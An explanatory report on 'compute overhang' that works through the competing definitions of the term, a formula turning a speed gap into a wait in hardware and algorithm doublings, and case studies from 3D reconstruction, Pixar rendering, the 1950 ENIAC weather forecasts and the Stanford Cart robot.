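# Compute Overhang: When Tasks That Take Hours of Computation Become Practical

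## What compute overhang means

Compute overhang is a mismatch between the computation a capability needs and the computation available to run it. The term comes from artificial intelligence forecasting, where it covers mismatches in both directions. A method may work but need more computation than anyone would sensibly use on it, or enough computation may be available before anyone has the method. Forecasters care because a capability can become common decades after it first works or almost immediately, depending on the direction and size of the mismatch.

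Huang, Chien and colleagues (2025), in *GaMO*, timed several methods of building a three-dimensional model of an office from six photographs. The model had to be good enough to show the room from places where no camera stood. GuidedVD-3DGS, which uses a video-generating AI model to invent the missing views, took about 3 hours and 20 minutes. GaMO, their own method, took 9 minutes and 54 seconds on the same graphics chip. Huang and colleagues attribute the saving to extending the photographs outward at their edges in a single pass, without generating new viewpoints.

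The slow method had already shown that six photographs contain enough information for a virtual tour of a room. It took an afternoon per room, so an estate agent could reasonably say the technology was not ready. The remaining obstacle was running time, which had to fall by a factor of about twenty. A forecaster can measure a gap like that and estimate how fast it is shrinking.

Running times are misleading unless someone checks that the outputs are comparable. *A Comparison of Multi-View Stereo Methods for Photogrammetric 3D Reconstruction* (Li, Vosselman and Nex, 2026) tested several programs on 100 aerial photographs, all with one chip. MASt3R took over three hours, the conventional program COLMAP about 22 minutes, VGGT about one minute and Fast3R about 16 seconds. Fast3R was more than 600 times faster than MASt3R, but their outputs may not be comparable. Several of the methods produced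 distorted models or no valid model at 50 and 100 photographs, and the paper gives accuracy figures only for sets of up to 20. Running time also depends on the number of photographs. MASt3R took about 18 minutes to process 50, so doubling the input multiplied its time roughly tenfold.

### Training, inference and the cost of a run

An AI model uses computation at two stages, training and inference. Training happens once and produces the model by adjusting its parameters (often billions of numbers) until its outputs are good enough. Inference is the computation the finished model uses each time someone runs it. A training run takes an enormous amount of computation and a single use takes little, but the uses add up. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts total spending on inference at a level comparable to the original training cost, and in some cases above it.

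The usual unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. In Erdil's model, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion FLOP per token. Most of this arithmetic can run in parallel, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. The work therefore usually runs on graphics chips (GPUs) and similar chips, which do very many operations at once, rather than on ordinary processors.

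Two different things can make a system "fast". Latency is how long one task takes from start to finish. Throughput is how many tasks a machine finishes per unit of time. The distinction sounds pedantic until one works through the simplest case in Erdil's paper, a model that fits on a single chip and answers short requests. For every token, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory and do the arithmetic for each request in the current batch. If the two overlap, the slower one sets the pace:

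time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, b is the number of requests it handles together, and C is its FLOP per second.

Put in some round, made-up numbers: 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, on a chip that reads 2 trillion bytes and does 800 trillion FLOP per second. Reading the parameters takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.02 milliseconds. A chip with a single user therefore spends nearly all its time on reading, and it could serve 400 users at once before any of them noticed a delay. Each user gets 125 tokens per second either way, while the chip's throughput rises from 125 tokens per second to 50,000. At a rent of $2 an hour, which Erdil assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, a million tokens cost about $4.40 with one user and about one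 cent with 400. (Real services come out dearer than this idealised sum. By figures that Erdil cites from 2024, Llama 3 8B, a model of this size, sold for about 20 cents per million tokens at the fastest provider on Nvidia chips.)

The cost of a run can fall by a factor of hundreds without anyone's answer arriving sooner. Paying more to get an answer sooner works only up to a point. A provider can split a model across several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and in Erdil's analysis, beyond a certain number of chips, adding another makes each token slower, whatever the budget. A robot that must react within a tenth of a second may therefore be unable to use a computation long after it has become cheap for a company that wants an archive translated overnight.

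Price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar buys. The imaginary chip above, rented at $2 an hour and kept fully busy, delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Dividing the operations in a task by that figure gives the minimum cost per run; the actual cost is usually higher because chips are rarely fully busy. Price-performance can fall even when the chip stays the same, because rents can rise. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rents for four-year-old H100s, after falling for some time, had begun to climb steeply because demand for AI was outpacing the supply of chips.

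*Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster hardware and more efficient algorithms can each shorten a run while the other is held fixed. It also distinguishes the speed of a performance from its level, meaning how well the system does the task. In the office reconstruction, the level was roughly sufficient, but the system was too slow.

### Three situations under one name

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference entry from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Owners can then use that hardware to run AI, so a great many powerful systems will probably exist soon after the first.

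The entry also describes an alternative, which it does not name, where the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI is then very expensive, so it stays rare. A reconstruction method that takes over three hours per office is a small, everyday example. People who call this a "compute overhang" mean that the method arrived before affordable hardware to run it.

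A hardware overhang is easy to imagine for current AI because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 10,000 GPUs to train and perhaps 8 to run. If these figures are even roughly right, anyone who could train the model already had enough hardware to run many copies of it.

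Zach Stein-Perlman proposed a third meaning, which concerns only training. He defines overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang* develops the idea and suggests measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. If the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP and a leading laboratory could carry out a 10^28 run within months, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude. *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open whether a laboratory could really do this, since a sudden jump in scale might waste much of the extra computation because developers learn from each run how to do the next. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* uses "hardware overhang" in a similar sense, for the catch-up growth that might follow a temporary ban on AI progress.

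If chips became ten times cheaper overnight, these kinds of overhang would not all change in the same direction. The slow reconstruction method would come closer to practical use, so that mismatch would shrink. A hardware overhang would grow, since the same money would run ten times as many copies. The room for larger training runs would probably grow too. Saying that cheaper chips reduce or increase the overhang is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which mismatch they mean.

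*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses C_req for the computation required to produce a given capability and C_phys for the effective computing capacity that the available infrastructure supports. If C_req is larger, the method needs more capacity than the hardware provides, but if C_phys is larger, the hardware was already sufficient and only the method was missing. Better algorithms lower C_req, so they can make a capability feasible without new chips. Stein-Perlman's definition does not fit this notation, because it compares the computation that laboratories now use for training with the computation they could soon use, and does not refer to a particular capability.

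### The case against the phrase

Stein-Perlman offered his definition half-heartedly. His main advice, in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, was to stop using the term or define it every time. He had seen researchers use several definitions, and when he asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they gave different answers. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.

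Other sources support him. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before, so the overhang depends on algorithms rather than the stock of chips. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected that if AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) came early, the compute overhang would be smaller and the advance that followed more gradual, but he did not say which mismatch he meant. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post tried to work it out. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* includes chip factories, digitised text and office work already done on computers in the overhang, all of it untapped before 2022. According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, "overhang" used to mean that inference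 is cheap, but this usage has become less common.

Stein-Perlman objected to more than the wording of his friends' favourite answer. He argued in the comments that, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI. Saying that enough hardware already exists therefore means almost nothing unless the speaker specifies the algorithms. He added that forecasters should look at how much hardware a laboratory uses and could use if it wanted, not at the world's total supply.

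A commenter disagreed, arguing that we can still meaningfully ask how likely it is that researchers are one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI with far less computation than the largest training runs to date. That seems right, but the claim is now about undiscovered algorithms, and the commenter concedes that such a concept is fuzzy and harder to reason about. The commenter also objected that Stein-Perlman's definition had moved away from the debate in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "hardware overhang". That debate was about how quickly AI would advance once human-level systems existed.

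The objection is much weaker when a working method exists. For the office, GuidedVD-3DGS took 3 hours 20 minutes on an RTX A6000, with six photographs as input. A different algorithm, chip or input would change that time, but we can state it without guessing at an undiscovered method. This is a good reason to begin with methods that already work but are still too slow on affordable hardware, and the discussion from here on is mainly about them.

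### Terms

This report uses "compute overhang" as the general term for a mismatch, with the side that is ahead specified each time. It uses "hardware overhang" in the AI Impacts sense, where hardware is plentiful before the software that could use it exists. For Stein-Perlman's meaning, it uses the phrase "room to scale up training."

A slow demonstration is a run that shows a capability works, but too slowly or expensively for ordinary use. The practical threshold is the running time or price at which the capability becomes worth using, and it depends on the purpose. *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) reports that the last refinement step alone takes a median of 19,506 seconds, about 5.4 hours, when its system reconstructs the large LaMAR image collection. That may be acceptable to someone who builds a map once and relies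 on it for a year, but it won't work for a robot that needs the map to take its next step.

Algorithmic progress means a fall in the number of operations needed for the same result. A doubling time is the period in which some measure of hardware, such as price-performance, doubles. The compute gap is the factor by which a task's present running time or cost exceeds what its intended use allows. For GuidedVD-3DGS and the office, the gap is about 20 if the user can wait ten minutes, and 12,000 if the user wants the room to appear within one second.

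## How many doublings separate hours from seconds

A gap of 12,000 separates GuidedVD-3DGS from a room that appears within one second. That looks hopeless, but hardware improves by repeated doubling, and 12,000 is only about 13.6 doublings. Anyone who knows how long a doubling takes can turn the gap into a date:

gap = present time / allowed time

doublings needed = log₂(gap)

wait = doublings needed × doubling time

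The base-2 logarithm of the gap is the number of doublings it spans, so an eightfold gap spans three doublings (log₂ 8 = 3). The same calculation works for a gap in cost.

Cutting an eight-hour computation to one minute requires a speedup of 480 times, or 8.9 doublings. Running it in real time for every frame of a video at 30 frames per second means finishing in 1/30 of a second, which requires a speedup of 864,000 times, or 19.7 doublings. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the one-minute version arrives in about 18 years and the video version in about 39. The video version needs 1,800 times more speed than the one-minute version but takes only a little over twice as long to reach.

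Better algorithms shorten the wait. After t years, hardware has cut the running time by a factor of 2^(t/d), where d is its doubling time, and algorithms have cut it by 2^(t/a), where a is the time in which they halve the work. The two factors multiply, so the rates in the exponents add:

wait = log₂(gap) / (1/d + 1/a)

With hardware doubling every two years and algorithms halving the work every nine months, the task gains 0.5 + 1.33 = 1.83 doublings a year, and 39 years becomes about 11. (Nine months is an assumption, though not a wild one for language models: *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly six to eight months.)

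| Target for an eight-hour task | Factor | Doublings | Wait, hardware only | Wait, hardware and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8 | 3.0 | 6 years | 1.6 years |
| One minute | 480 | 8.9 | 18 years | 4.9 years |
| One second | 28,800 | 14.8 | 30 years | 8.1 years |
| One video frame | 864,000 | 19.7 | 39 years | 10.8 years |

The forecast depends on the logarithm of the gap, so it is not very sensitive to errors in the gap's size. A tenfold error moves the date by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings, whether the gap is a factor of 100 or a million. That is 6.6 years with hardware progress alone and 1.8 years with both kinds of progress.

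Errors in the doubling time affect the forecast more than errors in the gap, because the whole wait scales with the doubling time. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, used 2.46 years for graphics chips. Our eight-hour task would reach video speed in 30 years with the first figure and 49 with the second. Shifting a forecast based on a two-year doubling time by the same 19 years would require misjudging the gap by a factor of about 700.

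The formula also assumes that each doubling makes a single run twice as fast. New hardware may raise only throughput, which helps only if the task can be split into parts that run in parallel. If the eight-hour job splits perfectly, 480 machines could finish it in one minute today, although the run would cost as much as it does on one machine.

### When it pays to wait

If computers keep getting faster, someone with a very long calculation might finish sooner by starting later. Gottbrath and his co-authors, astronomers at the University of Arizona, called this waiting "slacking" and correctly worked out when it saves time.

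Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on a computer bought today. If the researcher waits s months and then buys a computer for the same money, the new one is 2^(s/18) times faster. The total time until the answer arrives is

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second, at first by N × ln 2 / 18 months. Waiting helps only if this reduction exceeds one month, so N must be greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. Any shorter calculation finishes earliest if it starts immediately.

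If a calculation would take more than 26 months on present hardware, the best plan is to wait until a new machine could do it in 26 months, and then begin. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months if started at once. The researcher instead takes a year off, buys a new computer, runs it for 26 months and finishes 3.25 months earlier. For a doubling time of d, the threshold is d / ln 2. A short program in the Frink language applies this formula, and its comments add the condition that the user should optimise the algorithm before waiting.

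Waiting for faster computers would make the eight-hour task finish sooner only if computer speed doubled in less than about five and a half hours. At a two-year doubling time, waiting a month shortens the run by about 14 minutes but delays the result by almost a month. Anyone who needs the result only once will therefore get it sooner by running the task now.

So the 18-year and 39-year waits matter when people want to run the task repeatedly or need each result within a time limit, but they are not advice about when to start. Repetition can push even a modest task past the threshold. A hundred thousand eight-hour runs, one after another on a single machine, would take 91 years. With a two-year doubling time, the owner would finish soonest by waiting ten years, replacing the machine, and then completing the runs in just under three years. In practice the owner would buy more machines, since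 the rule assumes a fixed budget and people with valuable work often find a larger one.

Training a large AI model is one of the few computations long enough for the rule to matter. Sevilla and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, turned the problem round. Gottbrath's group fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish, while Epoch's fixed the finish and looked for the most computation per dollar. A run that starts at time S and ends at T delivers

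H(S) × (T − S)

where H(S) is the price-performance of the chips on sale at the start. If H grows at a continuous yearly rate g, this product is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. Since g equals ln 2 / d, the answer is again d / ln 2. With hardware doubling every 2.46 years, it comes to about 3.6 years. A developer who plans a longer run would get more computation by starting later on better chips.

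Other kinds of progress shorten the limit, because their growth rates add to g. Sevilla's group used a figure from earlier work on image recognition, a 44-fold improvement in algorithms over seven years, which reduces the longest sensible run to 1.2 years. Growing budgets give developers another reason to wait and reduce the limit further, to 6.5 months. That reason is weaker if a developer can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, because the run can then use money that arrives later, although its training method may still be limited to what its designers knew at the start. An analysis that Epoch added in May 2026 puts the limit at 10.2 months if chips can be added this way.

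The fixed deadline looks artificial, because a laboratory can usually let a run continue for a few more weeks. Sevilla's group replies that many laboratories start at different times, so in any quarter the model trained with the most computation will come from a run of nearly the best length. That seems right if the competitors have similar budgets, but a laboratory with three times the money could choose a poor length and still use the most computation. The result also doesn't apply to developers who rent a small share of the available chips, because they have reason to wait until shortly before the deadline and then train briefly on many chips at once.

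In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35. It estimated that the longest worthwhile training run would then be 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times for the largest language models had been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want more computation would have to use more or better chips instead of longer runs.

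### Deadlines, interactive use and price

The waiting rule says nothing about how fast is fast enough, and a single task can have several practical thresholds.

A weather forecast is useful only if it is finished before the weather it predicts. In March 1950, five meteorologists arrived at Aberdeen, Maryland, to try forecasting the weather by computer. They used ENIAC, an army machine with 18,000 valves that filled a large room and usually ran for only a few hours between failures. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes 33 days and nights of work that used about 100,000 punched cards. The team made four 24-hour forecasts from weather data recorded in early 1949.

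Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, including the handling of the cards, so the team could just keep pace with the weather as long as ENIAC didn't break down. But a forecast has to arrive before the weather to be useful. Finishing in one hour would have required a 24-fold speed-up, or about 4.6 doublings.

Jule Charney, who led the project, later called the running time "purely a technological problem". Two years after the ENIAC runs, his group made the same prediction in five minutes on a new computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. This was a 288-fold speedup, or 8.2 doublings, which would have taken about 16 years at one doubling every two years. Early computing advanced in jumps from one machine to the next, so a doubling time fitted to a long trend can be badly wrong for someone who is about to get a new machine.

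Weather services began to use computer forecasts routinely within about five years of the experiment. They needed forecasts to be accurate as well as fast. When Lynch reconstructed the four forecasts and scored them on how well they predicted differences in pressure across the map, three did substantially better than assuming the weather would stay the same, and one did about as well.

Lynch ran the reconstructions on a laptop, where the main loop of a 24-hour forecast took about 30 milliseconds. ENIAC had taken about three million times as long, a difference of 21.5 doublings in some 57 years, or one every 2.7 years. Lynch doubts that this ratio has a precise meaning, and it compares a whole day's work on ENIAC, including card handling, with a single loop of a program. In *Forecasts by PHONIAC*, Lynch and Lynch then ran the same forecast on a Nokia 6300 mobile phone, which finished the loop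 in less than one second. ENIAC drew 140 kilowatts and the phone about 1.5 watts, so the energy used for the computation fell by even more than the running time.

For a forecaster with a deadline, most of those doublings were worthless. Five minutes was already early enough for tomorrow's weather, and 30 milliseconds for the same forecast would have changed nothing. (A meteorologist would use the extra speed for a more detailed forecast, which is a different task.)

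Interactive use has no such sharp threshold. A person repeatedly changes something and looks at the result, so the running time determines how many attempts fit into a day. AIwire (2016) reports that one iteration of an average shot in a Disney animated film took 12 hours, so an artist who moved a lamp in the evening saw the effect the next morning. Even one doubling can be valuable here. In AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026), an artist who used the company's cloud service for a competition entry recalls that images took about half as long to compute, which allowed ten to twenty more attempts. AMD has an interest in telling this story, but the effect is what one would expect.

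A speedup of about nine times, or only 3.2 doublings, has brought some of Pixar's work close to the interactive threshold. According to VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026), the gain comes from a new version of the studio's software, which uses graphics chips alongside ordinary processors to compute full frames for artists at their desks. Once a shot is in memory, the artists see changes almost in real time.

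Artists can also cross the threshold early by accepting a grainier image. Many film images come from path tracing, which simulates rays of light moving around a scene and averages multiple samples for each pixel. A preview with one-hundredth of the samples takes roughly one-hundredth of the time, which is equivalent to about 6.6 doublings in speed.

Price is a different kind of threshold because it depends on the alternatives. Path tracing was very expensive at first. Jim Kajiya introduced it in 1986 with a 256-by-256-pixel image of two spheres. According to the textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, the image took seven hours on an IBM computer that had cost roughly $280,000 when it was released. If the computer ran continuously for five years, those seven hours cost about $45, excluding electricity and staff. A frame of 2048 by 1536 pixels has 48 times as many pixels and would have cost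 over $2,000. A film with 100,000 such frames would have cost more than $200 million in computing alone, even if every frame were as simple as Kajiya's image.

Studios had an alternative called Reyes that needed less computation. It drew surfaces without following light around the scene, and it faked shadows and reflections. Pharr, who co-wrote the textbook, compares Kajiya's image of spheres with a Reyes image from 1987. The Reyes image took slightly less time, 6 hours and 27 minutes, and had 12 times as many pixels and far more detail.

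Pixar moved its films to path tracing only about a decade ago, some thirty years after the spheres. Cheaper computation was part of the reason. The other part, according to the textbook, was that path tracing saved artists' time, because they no longer had to adjust shadows by hand or rework materials that looked wrong under new lighting. Savings on wages could therefore make a method worth using while it still needed more computation than its rival. A forecaster who compares only computing costs would predict adoption too late.

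The thresholds also depend on different measures of hardware. Latency matters when there is a deadline or an impatient user, while a price threshold depends on price-performance. According to AIwire, Disney aimed for throughput in its data centres, which does little for an artist waiting for one frame.

### When the task grows with the hardware

All of these calculations keep the task the same while the hardware improves. Lynch's forecast, for example, followed the 1950 method exactly. Film studios, however, change the task as hardware improves. The graphics pioneer Jim Blinn observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant", which people in the field call Blinn's law. Rendering means computing an image from a description of a scene.

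The published frame times are rough and sometimes inconsistent, but they broadly fit the law. For *Toy Story*, Pixar's first feature film, from 1995, VFX Voice gives an average of seven hours a frame, while the blog post *Rendering Frames at Pixar* gives two hours. For *Cars*, from 2006, the same post gives 15 hours, and D23, Disney's official fan site, gives 17, with some frames taking as long as a week. *Cars 2*, from 2011, took 11.5 hours a frame, according to Gizmodo's *12,500 CPU Cores Were Required to Render Cars 2*.

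According to the figures in *Rendering Frames at Pixar*, Pixar's computing power grew about 300-fold between *Toy Story* and *Cars*. Using all of that increase to speed up the old frames would have cut rendering time from two hours to 24 seconds per frame. A forecaster in 1995 who applied the gap formula to "a frame of a Pixar film" would have been wrong by a factor of more than two thousand, even with a perfect hardware forecast.

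Pixar used the computation to make more elaborate pictures. *Ray Tracing for the Movie 'Cars'*, by Christensen, Fong and colleagues, describes a racing scene with 75,000 cars as spectators and another scene with nearly 1,000 light sources. The directors also wanted the cars to reflect one another accurately, which meant tracing rays of light between them. To reduce the work, Pixar's programmers had the software use a coarse version of whatever a widely spreading ray hit and keep recently used pieces of the scene in memory. On a test image of 15 cars, these methods cut the time on the same computer from 15 hours and 45 minutes to 106 minutes, almost a factor of nine. The average frame of *Cars* still took longer than one of *Toy Story*, because the savings made more ambitious scenes practical.

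Pixar also bought more machines. Fortune (2015) reports about 3,000 processors for *Cars* and about 20,000 for *Monsters University*, whose furry hero had 5.5 million hairs, up from 1.1 million in *Monsters, Inc.* (2001). An AMD executive quoted in CRN's *Pixar's 'Elemental' Film Required Over 150,000 AMD CPU Cores, Exec Says* (2024) said *Elemental* used more than 150,000 processor cores. AMD supplied the chips, and cores and processors are different units, but the growth is still clear.

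*Physically Based Rendering* explains Blinn's law by the limits a studio works under. The studio's hardware, release date and number of frames set the most computation it can use on each frame. Artists always want more than that, so they use all they get. As hardware gets faster, the time allowed per frame hardly changes, and the work done on each frame grows to fill it.

Growth of this kind fits into the formula as a negative rate. If the work that users expect from each run doubles every w years, then

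wait = log₂(gap) / (1/d + 1/a − 1/w)

Suppose that the demands of the eight-hour task double every year. Hardware and algorithms still contribute 1.83 doublings a year, but growing demands cancel one of them, so the wait for video speed rises from 11 years to about 24. If demands grow as fast as hardware and algorithms improve, the gap never closes. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean the task people run today or the one people will want by then. Blinn's law doesn't delay today's task, because its demands stay fixed, just as a frame of the original *Toy Story* needs no more computation now than it did in 1995.

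A film's demand for computation can't exceed what the hardware can deliver for long, though, because the film has to come out. The first frames of the city of towers in Pixar's *Coco* (2017) took 1,000 hours each, a crew member recalls in an interview with the software company Foundry. The team fixed a few bugs, cut the time to 450 hours and kept looking for ways to reduce it. *Toy Story 5* ran into the same limit in 2026. Its artists had software that could show some frames almost in real time, but the script called for 50 Buzz Lightyears and 50 toy horses, and the first shots with all 100 crashed both the software and the computers.

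## What a slow demonstration proves: the Stanford Cart

The gap formula uses a task's current running time, so it works only for tasks that some program can already do. If no program can do the task at any speed, faster chips may not help. The Stanford Cart, a robot that took about five hours to cross a room in 1979, is a good case for examining what a very slow success proves. Three years earlier, the head of the laboratory had told the robot's programmer that a slow demonstration should already be possible if slow hardware were all that held back computer vision.

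The Cart was a small electric vehicle with bicycle wheels and a television camera. According to *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012), a graduate student built it in 1960–61 to study how someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, spent much of the 1970s getting it to drive itself. The camera sent pictures by radio to a DEC KL-10 mainframe, which sent back commands for the motors.

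### One step of the Cart

*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how, at each stop, the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. A nearby chair shifts much farther between such pictures than a distant wall does.

The program then chose about 30 small patches, called features, in the middle picture. The patches had to be recognisable in the other pictures, so the program scored each small window by how much neighbouring pixels differed. It summed the squared differences in each of four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and used the lowest sum as the score. Only corners and similar patches scored well, because a blank wall has sums near zero in every direction and a straight edge has a sum near zero along its length.

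To find a feature in another picture, the program began with copies of both pictures shrunk sixteenfold in each dimension. It slid a 6-by-6-pixel patch containing the feature from one copy over the other, noted the best match, and then searched only that area in a copy shrunk eightfold. It repeated this with larger copies until it reached the full-size picture. Searching the small copies first saved time and made mistakes less likely, because the early patches included a lot of the feature's surroundings.

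Any two of the pictures give an estimate of a feature's distance:

distance = focal length × separation of the camera positions / shift in the picture

Nine pictures make 36 pairs, so the program had 36 distance estimates for each feature. It plotted each estimate as a small bell curve, narrower for pairs taken farther apart because those are more precise, and added the curves together. Correct estimates clustered while wrong ones scattered, so two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to outweigh the errors. If the highest peak was too low, the program dropped the feature.

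The program also had to work out where the Cart was, since the Cart's movements matched its commands only to within about 20% at best. It looked for the features from the previous stop in the new pictures and compared their positions. Two fixed objects stay the same distance apart wherever the camera is, so a feature whose distance from most of the others had changed was probably a mismatch. The program discarded the worst of these, checked again, and usually ended with 10 to 20 reliable features. It then calculated the movement that best fit the changes in their positions.

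To plan a route, the program represented each feature as a circle on the floor. It treated the Cart, which was a metre square, as a circle three metres wide to leave a safety margin, and looked for the shortest route through the gaps. The Cart drove a little under a metre along this route, stopped, and took nine more pictures.

Each step took 10 to 15 minutes, so a 20-metre course took about five hours. In a later essay, Moravec gives 30 metres for the same five hours. *First Robot 3D Mapping and Navigation in Ordinary Settings*, a short Carnegie Mellon history of the project, reports that the Cart blundered every few tens of metres, or roughly once per crossing.

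Vision took only part of this time. Moravec divides a 15-minute step into three roughly equal parts. The computer spent the first five minutes getting the nine pictures into memory. This was slow because the video equipment often lost lines or let the image roll, so the program captured 30 raw images for every picture and averaged those that agreed. Finding and matching features took another five minutes. The program spent the last five updating the map, planning the route and drawing diagrams of what it was doing.

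This matters for a forecast because a chip that speeds up one part doesn't speed up the others. For his next robot, Moravec expected new equipment to cut the first part to under a second per picture and do the vision nearly 100 times faster. If mapping and planning had still taken five minutes, a step would have taken over five minutes, less than a threefold speedup. To reach the tenfold speedup he hoped for, he also had to cut mapping and planning to about 80 seconds, and he was relying partly on better algorithms to do that.

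### What went wrong in the failed runs

Moravec recorded three full runs, two indoors and one outdoors, and two indoor attempts that he abandoned early. He calls the long indoor runs nearly perfect. In one, the Cart steered around a chair and two cardboard obstacles before it met a cluttered wall. He had to stop the other before the Cart passed its last gap, because the battery was running down and the load on the computer was rising. A faster computer would probably have let the Cart finish.

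Outdoors, the scene changed while the program was computing. Shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program often chose their sharp edges as features to track. It treated the moving shadows as fixed objects, which caused errors in its estimate of the Cart's position. As the errors grew, the same obstacle appeared on the map in two places and seemed to block a clear path. Moravec restarted the program to erase the map. The program then failed to detect a large cardboard shape four metres ahead, and the Cart drove into it.

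If each step had been a hundred times faster, the shadows would have moved about half a centimetre. Faster hardware would therefore have solved the shadow problem, but shadows were only one cause of the position errors. The program already predicted how far each command would move the Cart, but did not use this prediction when discarding mismatched features. Moravec added the prediction to that step and reran the program on the recorded outdoor pictures. Almost all the position errors disappeared, even though the shadows still moved between pictures.

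The cardboard obstacles exposed a weakness that running the same program on a faster computer would not have fixed. Moravec had made trees and rocks from clean white cardboard, which gave the program few corners to find. It always detected a chair placed in front of the Cart, but it failed to detect the cardboard about half the time. Moravec found that before each collision the program had located a few points on the obstacle, then discarded them because it could not match them after the next move. He concluded that letting the route planner use those points would have prevented the worst failures, though the Cart would occasionally have detoured around something that wasn't there.

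An earlier version of the robot had no sliding camera and judged distances from pictures taken as the Cart rolled forward. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, reports that this version calculated the wrong position on 10 to 20% of its steps. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row would be about 12% at the lower rate and 1% at the higher. He then noticed that his pet lizards swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly, and built the sliding camera to do the same. Its nine overlapping views solved most of the problem.

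Limited computing power, and not only the lack of a method, held back the early version. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec complains that each picture took several minutes to process, and that he often needed tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped. He thought that taking pictures at much shorter intervals would almost certainly improve the results and would need little new programming. But he couldn't reasonably try it, because such ideas made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so a run would take days or weeks instead of hours.

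### Moravec and McCarthy

Moravec had estimated the shortage of computing power in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, which compared the laboratory's computer with human eyesight. The essay starts from one simple operation on a picture, such as subtracting from each pixel the average of its surroundings. On the laboratory's older PDP-10, the KA model, this took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A picture of a million pixels is 16 times as large, so it would take at least 160 seconds.

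For the human side, he noted that the optic nerve has about a million fibres and assumed that the eye handles ten images a second. He estimated that the brain's visual area is thick enough for about a thousand layers, each performing one simple operation. That makes 10,000 operations on million-pixel images every second. The computer needed 160 seconds for one, so it was too slow by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

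Moravec reduced the figure to 100,000 because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. The thousand layers are the weakest part of the estimate, since he assumed that the rest of the visual system computes about as intensively as the retina, which scientists understood much better. A separate calculation, based on the number of neurons in the whole brain and how often they can fire, also gave a factor of about a million.

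Moravec concluded that brute-force solutions to most problems in artificial intelligence were already known and would work with enough computing power. He thought researchers were wasting their time on clever ways to avoid the computation.

John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory and was Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks. In his notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he used Moravec's own figures against him. Fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The laboratory's newer KL-10 would need 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. McCarthy argued that if Moravec really had a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it on one picture and show everyone the result.

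McCarthy called the claim about known solutions "simply false". He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. But he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the million-fold increase. He believed that well-programmed computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision.

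McCarthy was right about the word "known". Moravec had estimated how much arithmetic the visual system does, but he did not have a list of the thousand operations, and nobody had the program that a nine-hour run needs.

But his argument leaves out the time it takes to find the program. If each trial takes nine hours, a thousand trials take about a year of uninterrupted computing, and a laboratory has to share its machine. Memory was another obstacle. Moravec later gave the KL-10's memory as 500 kilobytes, and a million-pixel picture at one byte per pixel is twice that size, before the program stores any results. So Moravec could have been right that progress in vision depended on faster computers, even though he had no slow demonstration in 1976.

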